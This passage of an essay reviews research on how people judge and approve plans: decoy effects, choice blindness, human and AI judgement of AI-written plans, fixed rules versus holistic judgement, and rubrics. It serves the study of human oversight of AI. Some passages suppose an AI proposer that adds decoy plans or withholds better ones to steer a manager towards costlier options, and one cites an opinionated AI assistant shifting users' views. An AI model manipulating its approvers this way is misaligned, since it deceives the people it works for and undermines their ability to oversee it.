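Later experiments have found the decoy effect with graphics as well as numbers, but not consistently. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) review experiments that produced it with bar graphs, scatter plots and rectangles of different sizes. Others found no effect with film titles, and at least one found a weak reversal with numbers. In their own experiment, whose design they committed to before collecting data, Hasan and colleagues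 showed people apartments as numbers or as graphs. They found a robust decoy effect across the conditions. Its strength depended on whether people saw numbers or graphs and on the order of the options, but not on whether each apartment had its own row or column.

These results don't contradict the earlier ones with photographs and drinks, because a graph still shows a quantity. They suggest that the effect needs attributes that people can measure against each other, however those attributes are presented.

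Hasan and colleagues describe a reanalysis of an earlier experiment in which the options stood side by side. The decoy helped the target in three of the six orders, hurt it in the two that put the competitor between the target and the decoy, and had little or no effect in the remaining one. A proposer might therefore keep the benefit of the decoy by listing the plans as A, B, B2, but lose it by listing them as B, A, B2.

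Evidence from real purchases suggests a small effect. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain. They chose pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other rated higher by users of a wine website. They then compared purchases across shops and days to see whether customers favoured one of the pair more when the other wines on sale were, on average, both more expensive and lower rated than it. These worse alternatives shifted preference towards that wine by roughly 1%, and the shift was weaker among people who bought wine often.

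The 1% figure is rough. Devine and colleagues inferred which wines were on the shelf from what other customers bought that day, and shops that stock different wines may attract different people. A shopper may also never look at most of the 5 to 20 wines in the set, whereas a manager with three plans will read all three. So the 1% probably understates how much a decoy could sway the manager, while the 9 points that Huber and colleagues found for options described by two numbers may overstate it.

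### Asking for a price, and learning from experience

How people are asked for their preferences affects how much the other options matter. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences...* reports 22 studies comparing people who chose between options with people who put a price on each. Across studies of decoys, the wording of gains and losses, and delays, context influenced the prices people gave less than it influenced their choices.

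One of the experiments offered 400 people two macarons sooner or three a week later. Among those who chose, 43% preferred the larger box when the smaller one was available immediately, and 88% did when both boxes were about a year away. Among those who stated prices, the figures were 76% and 88%. The researchers think the shift was smaller with pricing because it makes people think of what similar things cost elsewhere, so the options in front of them have less influence. They expect pricing to reduce the shift only when an attribute of the options is correlated with market prices, as the number of macarons is.

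A clinic's closure days have no market price. The manager could look up the rent on temporary rooms, but not the value of a postponed appointment. Asking for a price would therefore protect the manager from the influence of the other options less than it protects someone buying cakes. It could also distort the answer, because people who price options give extra weight to features already stated in money.

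If a preference is unsettled because the situation is new, someone who has experienced the results of their choices should rely less on comparisons between the options. Liu and Trueblood tested this in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, with online workers choosing among small jobs. Each job involved counting circles or squares, and the jobs differed in how many shapes appeared at a time and how many rounds there were. In some blocks, the workers had to do the job they picked, so they could learn whether they minded long jobs more than difficult ones.

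Context still affected their choices after this experience, but in the opposite direction from usual. Adding a decoy or an extreme option made workers less likely to choose the job that such an option usually favors. Liu and Trueblood ran another experiment using the same numbers for consumer goods and gambles, without letting people try the options first. They concluded that the reversal was robust, and they don't attribute it to experience. Computer simulations suggested several possible causes, including imprecise impressions of the options.

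Regular wine buyers were less affected by inferior neighbouring options, while the workers who counted shapes stayed sensitive to context even after 40 rounds of practice. Years of drinking wine may teach people more about their tastes than an hour of counting shapes. The reversals also mean that a proposer who adds B2 to sell B can't be sure whether it will make a particular manager more or less likely to choose B.

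### Whether the change lasts

A manager who picks B because of B2 might go back to A if the proposer withdrew B2 the next day. In that case the decoy changed the manager's choice but not a lasting preference. To tell whether a preference has changed lastingly, researchers need to remove the decoy and ask again, which few decoy experiments did.

In Shen and Liu's *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* (2016), students chose among products in six categories, such as laptops and toothpaste, either from pairs or from pairs with a decoy. After about 5 minutes on an unrelated questionnaire, they chose from new sets that contained the original pair and a compromise between the two. Students who had seen decoys picked the compromise 31% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had seen only pairs and 49% for a group that had made no earlier choices.

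Shen and Liu conclude that the decoys helped students learn how much each attribute mattered to them, so they had less need for a safe middle option. But the researchers had decided which attribute each decoy would favour, so a student who came away more certain that memory matters more than speed could have picked up that view from the decoy rather than learned what already mattered to them. Shen and Liu's tests also treated each student's six choices as if six different people had made them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. And students who avoided the compromise could have picked either of the other two products, so the totals don't show how many stayed with the one the decoy had favoured.

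Their review of other work finds reports of constructed preferences that lasted for years and of others that faded within minutes.

#### Arbitrary starting points

The best-known evidence that such an influence can persist is the experiment in which a first figure of 10 or 50 cents affected how much people later demanded to listen to unpleasant sounds. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found the same pattern, which they called coherent arbitrariness, with ordinary goods. People who first considered the last digits of their social security number as a price then offered more for items such as wine if those digits were high.

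Replications have found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with sounds and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. An arbitrary number can probably affect a price when people have little else to go on, but the original experiments are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

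Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, raise the further doubt that arbitrary influences might fade if people started with preferences that mattered to them. They also describe research in which people paid to avoid pain. Within a session, people consistently paid more to avoid the worse of two pains, but what they would pay to avoid a given pain varied widely with how much money they had been given and the pain they were comparing it with. The participants knew which pain was worse but had no stable idea of what avoiding it was worth, much as a manager can be sure that 4 days is better than 10 without knowing what the difference is worth.

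A related theory holds that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have come across. A 10-day closure would seem long after drafts with closures of 3, 4 and 5 days, and short after drafts with closures of 15, 20 and 30. Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015) reported support for this in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*. When they changed the range of sums and probabilities in a series of gambles, they altered the curves that economists use to describe how people value money and treat risk, which are supposed to reflect a person's own tastes. Alempaki and colleagues (2019), including Stewart, reproduced the effect in several experiments but interpreted it differently. It is therefore safer to say that the options in an experiment affect the preferences researchers infer than that they reshape people's underlying values.

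#### Defending a choice one didn't make

People may also come to prefer an option because they believe they chose it. Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenters sometimes used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked people why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap, and some gave reasons that fit only the rejected face, such as its earrings. The researchers call this choice blindness. At a supermarket stall, shoppers who tasted two jams or smelled two teas noticed a swap no more than a third of the time. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, shoppers noticed fewer than half of the swaps.

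In a later experiment, people saw the same pairs of faces again and chose a second time. They picked their original choice 93% of the time when the experimenters had not swapped the faces, but only 56% of the time after a swap. Being told that they had preferred a face, and giving reasons for it, apparently made many people prefer it.

This is stronger evidence of a changed preference than the decoy experiments provide, because the trick was over by the time people chose again. But they chose again from the same pairs, and may have wanted to be consistent with what they thought they had said. Most people also have little at stake in which of two strangers is more attractive. Johansson and colleagues report choice blindness for political opinions as well, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to indifference.

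Swapping the choice also avoids a flaw in older research on whether choosing changes preferences. In the usual experiment, people rated several items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise and the rejected item's rating tended to fall. As Johansson and colleagues explain, the economist Keith Chen showed that this can happen even if choosing doesn't change preferences. Suppose a manager slightly prefers B to A but rates both 6. The manager then chooses B, and on another day rates B 7 and A 6, because the second ratings reflect the small preference that already existed. Many of the studies made this problem worse by dropping people whose choice contradicted their first ratings, who were likely to have weak preferences. In the original 1956 study, this removed 21% of participants.

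Researchers have since designed versions that correct for the flaw. A meta-analysis of these versions, *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), still found that people came to value an option more after choosing it. So if a decoy leads a manager to prefer B, approving B may itself strengthen that preference after the decoy has gone.

### Suggestions from AI systems

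An AI proposer usually chooses which plans to show and also writes the case for each one. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a survey also leaned towards it. The survey came straight after the writing, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

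Changes in belief can last much longer. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI system that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A conspiracy theory is a claim about facts, so this result is more relevant to whether an approver will accept a proposer's forecast than to what the approver values. The AI also gave people evidence, which is a legitimate way to change someone's mind. The AI did not control a set of options in either experiment, and both used systems that are now several generations old.

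### Which decisions a proposer could sway

Suppose that 100 managers face the clinic decision and split evenly between A and B. If B2 had the average effect that Huber and colleagues found, about 59 would choose B. If it had the effect that Devine and colleagues found in shops, about 51 would. If plan C had the same effect as the expensive camera, 22 managers would choose A, 57 would choose B and 21 would choose C. A proposer who earns more from costlier plans would then do better with C than with B2, because 78 managers would choose B or C, which both cost more than A. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because choosing a camera in a classroom is very different from moving a clinic.

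Most of the managers who changed their minds would have been nearly indifferent to begin with. A manager who values a closed day at £15,000 needs to raise that figure by only 11% to prefer B. One who values it at £8,000 would have to more than double the figure, and a single added plan is unlikely to cause that. The proposer therefore has most influence when the decision is close, which is also when choosing the wrong plan matters least by the approver's own standard. For the manager at £15,000, B is worse than A by £10,000 on a total of £350,000. If a manager has no rate at all for a closed day, there is no such limit on how far the other plans could move the choice.

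How the plans are presented matters too. Decoys have worked best in situations like reading a one-page table of costs and closure days. A manager who instead visits both buildings and talks to the staff is more like the people who tasted drinks or looked at photographs. Tables make plans easier to compare, but they let the proposer control which few numbers the manager looks at.

Whether the influence lasts hardly matters for a decision the manager makes only once. A manager who signs a lease on Monday because of B2 can't undo it on Friday, when B2 no longer seems relevant. With repeated approvals, such as a programmer accepting an AI system's plans every day, each mistake may be easier to reverse, but earlier drafts can also set the standard by which the programmer judges later ones.

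Adding plans still gives a proposer less influence than withholding them. A decoy can't change the choice of a manager whose preferences are firm, but leaving out plan D (£240,000 and 5 days) can leave even that manager with a worse plan.

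## Whether people pick the plans that work

Even a clinic manager who sees every possible plan can approve the wrong one if the work overruns. Each closed day costs £20,000, so plan B's full cost is £380,000 if its builders finish in the promised 4 days and £440,000 if they take 7. Plan A's is £400,000. If these are the only two possibilities for B, its expected cost is lower than A's only when the probability of finishing on time is above two-thirds. The manager has to judge, mostly from a document, whether the builders are that reliable.

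Rejected plans usually go untried, but a recent experiment with short AI-written plans got round this difficulty.

### Preferred plans and helpful plans

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, gave 126 people a set of 300 questions to work on. Some were maths problems with several steps, and others were trivia questions that required several facts. For each question, an AI model had written two plans, which were lists of steps that led towards the answer without revealing it. Each round went as follows:

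1. The person read the question and both plans, and marked which plan would help them answer more quickly and accurately. They could also call it a tie.
2. The researchers gave them one of the two plans at random, whichever they had preferred.
3. The person followed that plan one step at a time, using a calculator or a web search, and had three minutes to find the answer.

This produced 5,584 comparisons between plans and 4,388 attempts to follow one. People were assigned plans at random, so they also carried out plans they would have turned down.

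To find out which plan in each pair was more helpful, the researchers couldn't simply average the results, since one plan might have gone to more skilled people. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates the difficulty of an exam question from the ability of the students who answer it. Each question and plan together had a difficulty *β*, and each person had a skill *θ*. In simplified form, the probability that a person's first answer was correct is

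*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*γ*(*θ* − *β*))),

where *γ* is how sharply the item separates skilled people from unskilled ones. If *γ* is 1, someone with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance of success at difficulty 0, and a 50% chance at difficulty 1. The model also used the time that people took when they answered correctly, with longer times pointing to greater difficulty. Both plans in a pair were for the same question, so the one with the lower *β* was the more helpful. Balepur and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used plain averages.

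People's preferences were a poor guide to which plan would help. The majority preferred the more helpful plan in 52.0% of maths pairs and 55.7% of trivia pairs, where tossing a coin would give 50%. The researchers also tried several ways of using AI to predict which plan would help people more, including reward models:

| Basis for predicting the more helpful plan | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
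| Which plan most people preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Which plan the AI model GPT-4o preferred | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Which plan worked better when a GPT-4o agent followed it | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Which plan six reward models scored higher | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

If half of the questions came from each subject, most people favoured the more helpful plan in about 152 pairs and the less helpful one in about 129, with ties in about 19. The researchers counted a tie as half a correct answer. Choosing by coin toss in all 300 pairs would score at least that well roughly one time in ten.

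These percentages probably understate how well people judge plans by a little. Only about seven people followed each plan, so the researchers must sometimes have mislabelled which plan in a pair was more helpful, and these errors pull every score in the table towards 50%. But the labels can't be entirely random, since the agent's results predicted them 62.7% of the time in trivia.

Balepur and colleagues avoided this problem with another comparison. They checked whether people did better when chance gave them the plan they had picked than when it gave them the other one, and found few differences in accuracy or speed. So people in this experiment were not choosing plans that helped them personally but looked unhelpful on average.

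### What drew people to the wrong plan

The researchers examined how five features of the plans related to people's preferences. People preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. In trivia, they liked plans that repeated words from the question. In maths, they liked plans with repetitive wording, perhaps because a list such as "find x, find y" looks orderly. Together, the five features explained about 12% of the variation in preferences in maths and 14% in trivia. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness in maths and 5% in trivia, where plans with fewer steps helped more.

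One of the misjudged pairs was about a basketball player who scores 345 points in 15 games. In each game she makes 4 free throws, worth 1 point each, and 5 two-point shots. The question was how many three-point shots she averages per game.

- **Totals first:** the free throws account for 60 points and the two-point shots for 150, which leaves 135 points. That is 45 three-point shots, or 3 per game.
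- **One game at a time:** she scores 345 ÷ 15 = 23 points per game. Taking away 4 and 10 leaves 9 points, or 3 three-point shots.

Most people preferred the plan that started with totals, which Balepur and colleagues attribute to familiar advice to add up before dividing. Only 30% of those who followed it got the right answer, while everyone who followed the other plan did. The researchers' summary of the totals plan leaves out the step of dividing points by 3 to get shots. If the plan also left out that step, anyone who followed it exactly would have answered 9.

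People could have caught a mistake like that by working through the plan before choosing, but they could hardly have foreseen some of the other problems. For example, one question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand team. One plan required people to find the answer in a single search, and when someone tried this, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it succeeded.

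The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts, by people and by the AI agent, to follow some of the least helpful plans. Most of the failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. An approver who confirms that every step of a plan is right still doesn't know whether the people doing the work will carry them out well.

A clinic move is very different from a three-minute quiz question with a known answer. The clinic manager has days to decide and can question the builders, but a move can go wrong in many more ways, and the proposer may have reasons to hide the risks. The quiz plans came from models released by 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers had checked them by hand, and people generally did better with either plan in a pair than people who chose to write their own. Many choices were therefore between two usable plans, so picking the worse one did little harm.

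### Choosing among ideas

An approver who can't predict which plan will work might ask for more drafts, hoping that one will be excellent. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, reasoned that people who generated more ideas would be more likely to select a good one.

Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) tested this in *Productivity is not enough*. Rietzschel's doctoral dissertation, *From Quantity to Quality* (2005), describes in detail an experiment with the same design. Students in 42 groups of three thought of ways to improve teaching in their psychology department and then picked the four best. In some groups the students worked together, while in others they worked alone and the researchers pooled their ideas. A trained rater scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and for feasibility.

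Students who worked alone produced an average of 57 ideas per group, compared with 27 for those who worked together. They also had more ideas that were above average in both originality and feasibility, 13 compared with 4. But the favourites they chose were only about as good as a random draw from their ideas. Originality averaged 1.50 for the favourites and 1.56 for all their ideas, while feasibility averaged 3.85 and 3.69. Each of these students had about 19 ideas, of which about 4 were above average on both scales, so many could have filled their list of favourites with such ideas.

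Other researchers have found mixed results. Rietzschel describes a 2003 study in which people who had generated ideas alone selected more original ones, and a 2004 study in which they produced more original ideas but were no better at selecting among them.

These students may have been better judges than the scores suggest. The rater scored originality and feasibility, not whether an idea would improve teaching, and nobody carried the ideas out. "Teach courses in smaller groups" counted as highly unoriginal, while using hypnosis to help students concentrate counted as highly original. A student who ranked smaller classes first may have sensibly predicted that they would improve teaching.

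In a 2010 paper, Rietzschel and the same colleagues traced the poor selections mainly to this kind of preference. People strongly favoured feasible and desirable ideas at the expense of original ones. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) also stresses this finding. Having people exclude ideas or rate their quality, to make them process the ideas differently, didn't help. Telling them to select creative or original ideas did lead to more original selections, but they were less satisfied with their choices, which were also rated less effective.

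A stated criterion can therefore change which ideas people pick, but their picks may be worse in ways the criterion doesn't cover. If a clinic manager told a colleague to shortlist the most innovative of ten drafts, the colleague would probably pick innovative plans, but might leave out the one most likely to finish on time. Without a criterion, the colleague might pick safe plans, which could be what the manager needs. In either case, the eight extra drafts are useful only if somebody can tell which are better.

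### Overall impressions and fixed rules

Someone who judges a plan as a whole has to notice what matters in it and then combine those observations into a verdict. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that people are good at noticing and bad at combining. In a study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, for example, expert doctors looked at tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each sample, and rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, and the overall ratings did not predict how long they survived, but a statistical formula that combined the features recorded by the same doctors did.

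The formulas in this research are usually simple linear models, which multiply each piece of information by a weight and add up the results. Dawes found that the weights don't have to be very good. At the University of Oregon, he compared several ways of predicting how staff would later rate psychology graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A model with statistically chosen weights reached 0.38 on new cases, and giving equal weight to test scores, grades and the quality of the student's previous college reached 0.48. The committee's figure is uncertain because it covers only 23 of the 111 students.

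Much larger reviews have since supported Dawes on the main point. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 17 studies that compared holistic judgements with fixed rules for predicting how applicants would do at work or in education. In every study, the experts had access to at least roughly the same information as the rule, and in many they had more. The figures below are average correlations between the predictions and what happened:

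| Outcome | Fixed rule | Holistic judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Student grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Converting these figures into choices between two options makes them easier to compare with the experiment on AI-written plans. If predictions and outcomes both follow a bell curve, a judge whose predictions correlate with outcomes at *r* will pick the better of two random candidates with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. For job performance, that is about 59% for holistic judgement and 64.5% for a fixed rule. The rule makes a difference over hundreds of hiring decisions, but it would only occasionally change the result of a single choice.

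The advantage is also uncertain for some outcomes. It disappeared for two of the five outcomes when Kuncel and colleagues used their strictest correction for formulas fitting one group of people better than another. The figure for holistic judgements of other academic results comes from only 161 students. However, the researchers couldn't correct for unreliable measures of performance, which probably made the gap look smaller than it was.

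They attribute the experts' weaker predictions partly to inconsistency. A judge might give great weight to past achievements for one candidate and little for the next. Earlier research found that such departures from a judge's usual weights added almost nothing to predictions, though they could help if the judge had spotted something special about each case. Dawes reports that a formula based on a judge's own past judgements usually predicts better than the judge does. If the clinic manager's scores for 30 imaginary plans reveal the manager's usual weights, applying those weights to plan 31 may work better than asking the manager about it.

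This counts against approving plans as a whole, at least when the approver is trying to predict how they will turn out. A manager who reads both drafts and goes with an overall impression might worry about the builders' inexperience in one and forget to check it in the other. The manager could instead give each plan a point if its builders have moved a clinic before, another if the equipment is already in stock, and another if the schedule includes spare days. Kuncel and colleagues say that when there are too few past cases to calculate weights, people can take them from earlier research or have experts, preferably several, set them.

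The research supports writing criteria down, but it doesn't show that people can write good ones before they see any plans. Dawes says that a formula can't decide what to look for, and calls this the special expertise of people. But as the business students' lists showed, people recognise many relevant objectives only when prompted. A manager might learn from a draft that spare days matter, add that to the list, and then apply it to every plan.

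A fixed rule can also miss a flaw that its author never thought of. Job applicants differ in their scores on the same tests, so a rule developed on past applicants will usually cover the next one. But a plan can fail for a reason specific to it, such as a removal lorry that doesn't fit down the street. None of the studies that Kuncel and colleagues combined involved judging plans, so the size of the advantage may not carry over.

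Equal weights won't settle what the manager values, either. They work for predictions when a higher score on each item makes success more likely, so a candidate who scores well on most items will probably succeed. Plan A is better on cost and plan B on closure, and the manager can't weight the two equally without first deciding how many pounds equal a day of closure. Dawes wanted to use linear models even where nobody can measure the outcome, such as a student's eventual fulfilment in their profession, but there no experiment can show that the formula chose better than the person did.

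### Experts judging research proposals

Everyone will know within two weeks whether the builders' plans worked. It can take years to learn whether a research proposal was worthwhile, and the people who fund or approve proposals rely heavily on expert judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied this judgement in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, to find out whether AI models could take over some of the work of assessing proposals.

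An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the other pair, so one partner persuading the other could not by itself raise the agreement rate.

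Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time overall. The rate was 68% when the person said they were strongly confident, but this was less than a fifth of cases. The discussions may have helped people recognise when they had good reason to be sure, without making their other judgements more reliable.

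For the final test, the researchers kept 92 pairs in which one person was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts would agree with that person's choice 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and most other models were near chance. The researchers selected these pairs for a clear winner, so the 77% is weak evidence of how often experts agree on proposals in general.

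The models made a mistake similar to one in the quiz-plan experiment, where people and AI models favoured plans that repeated the question's wording. When both proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, although their instructions warned against this. Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

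Nobody carried out the proposals, so matching an expert's choice doesn't show an ability to predict which research would succeed. The experts who agreed 77% of the time could all have been wrong. Each researcher also had only 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or about 6 minutes per proposal, before the discussions. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

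The recorded discussions help explain why the experts disagreed so often:

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work or how AI systems would behave | 23% |
| Different views of a proposal's importance, practicality and novelty, or how to combine them | 21% |
| One person had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One person did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
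| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Differences over predictions were about as common as differences over what makes a proposal valuable. A single score from 1 to 5 mixes the two, so the proposer can't tell from a low score whether the expert expects the research to fail or cares less about its subject. Misreading and ignorance of earlier work account for about a quarter of the other disagreements, and an approver could easily reduce both by asking a second person to read the same plan.

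Experts can sometimes separate how good a proposal looks from how likely it is to succeed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals written by AI agents, which had read a field's literature up to the end of 2025, with papers that people in that field published in 2026. Expert reviewers, who did not know which were which, rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. The reviewers were only forecasting success, and the human ideas had an advantage because they had already led to published papers. Still, the result suggests that good writing is a poor reason to approve an AI-drafted plan.

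### When people judge plans well

Holistic judgement can be useful even when a fixed rule would do better. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) combined 39 studies in which assessors used several methods to examine a job candidate and then made an overall judgement. Their recommendations were useful predictors of job performance. This is compatible with Kuncel and colleagues' average of 0.28 for holistic judgements of job performance, which is well above zero.

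People seem to do especially well when they judge one thing at a time against a clear standard. SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, a summary from the professional society for workplace psychologists, describes a 2022 reanalysis in which structured interviews predicted job performance best. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a set scale. The interviewer still has to judge each answer, but doesn't have to form an overall impression from an unplanned conversation.

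Dawes describes one group of experts who predicted well from the facts in front of them. In a 1976 study, Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. Half of the firms did. The officers used five financial ratios they had requested, and classified 74% of the firms correctly. Formulas based on the officers' own judgements classified 72% correctly. When another psychologist reanalysed the data after rescaling the ratios, most of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they were based on. Libby thought the officers might have done well because they were highly skilled and bankruptcy is a clear-cut outcome.

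Loan officers also get feedback, since they find out which of their borrowers fail to repay. People who follow plans get some too. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, participants became faster and more accurate as they answered more questions, but practice in carrying out plans wouldn't necessarily teach them to choose better ones. They followed only one plan from each pair, so they never learned how they would have done with the other. Likewise, if B overruns, the clinic manager won't know whether A would have overrun too.

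People can also reject plans with obvious flaws. Balepur and colleagues included four attention checks, two of which were comparisons where one plan was clearly wrong, and excluded only seven people for failing. The near-chance results came from plans that had already passed a check by hand. So approvers may be useful for catching bad plans even when they can't tell which of two reasonable plans is better. A manager would surely notice a schedule that left no time to connect the water supply, if it listed the work in enough detail.

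Testing a plan may be more informative than reading it. When the GPT-4o agent tried both plans in a pair, its results identified the one that would help people more in 60% of pairs on average, compared with 54% for people's preferences. With 300 pairs, a gap of that size could still be due to chance, and an AI agent doesn't make all the mistakes that a person would. But a trial can expose problems that reading would miss, like the one that made the single search for the Auckland Aces fail. For the clinic, the manager could phone the builders' previous clients and ask how long their closures lasted, or have the builders move one consulting room over a weekend. Either would probably give the manager a better idea of whether 4 days is realistic than rereading the schedule would. Prototypes extend this idea to testing larger parts of a plan.

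## Whether stating criteria first protects the judgement

Suppose the clinic manager phones previous clients of plan B's builders and learns that the builders often finish late. A manager with no favourite will probably count this against B, but one who already likes B may decide that a few late days hardly matter, or that old clients are a poor source of information. A manager who had written down beforehand how much lateness matters and whose word to trust would have to contradict themselves to excuse B. Experiments suggest that such commitments can work, but their effect depends heavily on what people commit to and what they know when they do so.

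### Redefining a job to suit the favourite

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) studied this kind of excuse in hiring in *Constructed Criteria*. In three experiments, people judged men and women for jobs that are stereotypically male or female. For the job of police chief, some applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education, and the researchers varied whether the man or the woman had each set of credentials.

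People tended to favour applicants of the gender stereotypically associated with the job. They didn't see the men and women as having different strengths, but they decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender had. When people committed to hiring criteria before learning an applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

The clinic manager could do the same thing without noticing. A manager who likes plan B's builders might conclude that a short closure matters most. If those builders had offered the cheap, slow plan, the same manager might have concluded that a clinic must watch its budget, which would sound just as reasonable.

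The commitment worked because people made it before they knew whom it would help. A manager who already knows that a friend's firm is fast and expensive can still favour the friend by writing "closure must be short" before any draft arrives.

Later work raises doubts about the gender bias in such experiments. *REVERSAL*, a blog post by one of the researchers involved, reports that three larger repeats of a different, influential experiment on hiring in science all found bias against men, whereas the original had found bias against women. *Creative destruction in science*, by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues including Uhlmann, treats a motive to discriminate as only one of four possible explanations for how people judge male and female candidates. The others are people's expectations, liberal ideology and participants' awareness of what a study is about.

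These doubts are mostly about whom evaluators favour, but an approver needs to know whether people bend their standards towards any favourite, and whether committing to criteria first stops them. Tierney and colleagues describe a test of this outside hiring. In 2011, Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross had studied people who believed that home care was better for children but planned to use day care. The researchers showed them supposed scientific studies that used two methods. One assigned children to home care or day care at random, and the other compared statistically matched children. People favoured whichever method suggested that day care did no harm.

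Charles Ebersole repeated this in 2019 with a large sample, and asked some participants which method they thought more valid before they learned the results. Participants who hadn't committed to an answer beforehand tended to reject the methods and findings of a study whose results challenged their prior beliefs. The reanalysis by Tierney and colleagues supported Ebersole's prediction that committing first would reduce the influence of those beliefs. Uhlmann worked on both the original study and the reanalysis, so the confirmation isn't fully independent.

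This kind of commitment concerns evidence, not values, and could help a manager predict which plan will work. Before making any calls, the manager could decide whether a builder's past record counts for more than a detailed timetable. The manager would then find it harder to dismiss the record just because it looked bad for B.

### Score sheets in five university searches

Many American universities now require the committees that hire academic staff to use rubrics, which are score sheets with a fixed list of criteria. Evidence on whether they make hiring fairer is mixed. Culpepper, White-Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Do Rubrics Live up to Their Promise?*, review two recent studies:

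- Blair-Loy and colleagues (2022) found that an engineering department hired more women after it introduced a rubric. Gender bias persisted in the scores for research, but women made up for it with higher scores for contributions to diversity. The rubric may therefore have helped by adding a criterion on which women did well, without making evaluators any more even-handed about research.
- Rivera and Tilcsik (2019) found that ratings of teaching were more consistent across genders on a six-point scale than on a ten-point one. The design of a score sheet can matter as much as the decision to have one.

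Culpepper and colleagues then watched five search committees at four universities, sitting in on 64 committee meetings, job talks and department meetings. Every committee used a rubric it had written itself, so the study can show how people use rubrics but not whether rubrics lead to better hiring.

A rubric helped one environmental engineering search committee discover favouritism. One member scored a candidate's research much higher than the others did, a gap the committee might not have questioned without written scores. When they stopped to discuss it, the member admitted raising the score to start a discussion, because the candidate's research was similar to the member's own. The candidate did not advance.

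In other cases, members agreed on a criterion and then read it in opposite ways. A chemical engineering committee scored candidates on how well their research fitted the department. Some members thought candidates fitted badly because nobody there did that kind of work, and others because the department already had an expert in it. Almost any candidate could fail on one reading or the other. Although the members had committed to the criterion in writing, they could still do what Uhlmann and Cohen's participants did.

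Committees that agreed on what would count as evidence had fewer such problems. The chemical engineering chair had members score a few sample applications first, and told them that one recent first-author paper earned at least three points for productivity. The clinic manager's "keep disruption low" has the same weakness as research fit, whereas "count the urgent appointments we would have to cancel" leaves less room for interpretation.

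All five committees relied on their rubrics less as the search went on. By the final stage, members were discussing whether a candidate had seemed lacklustre or had a champion in the department, and they raised different points about different candidates. Culpepper and colleagues concede that this is partly natural. If every finalist meets the criteria, a committee needs something else to choose by. But the committees were using unwritten criteria at the final choice, when a favourite benefits most.

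### Learning the range before seeing the options

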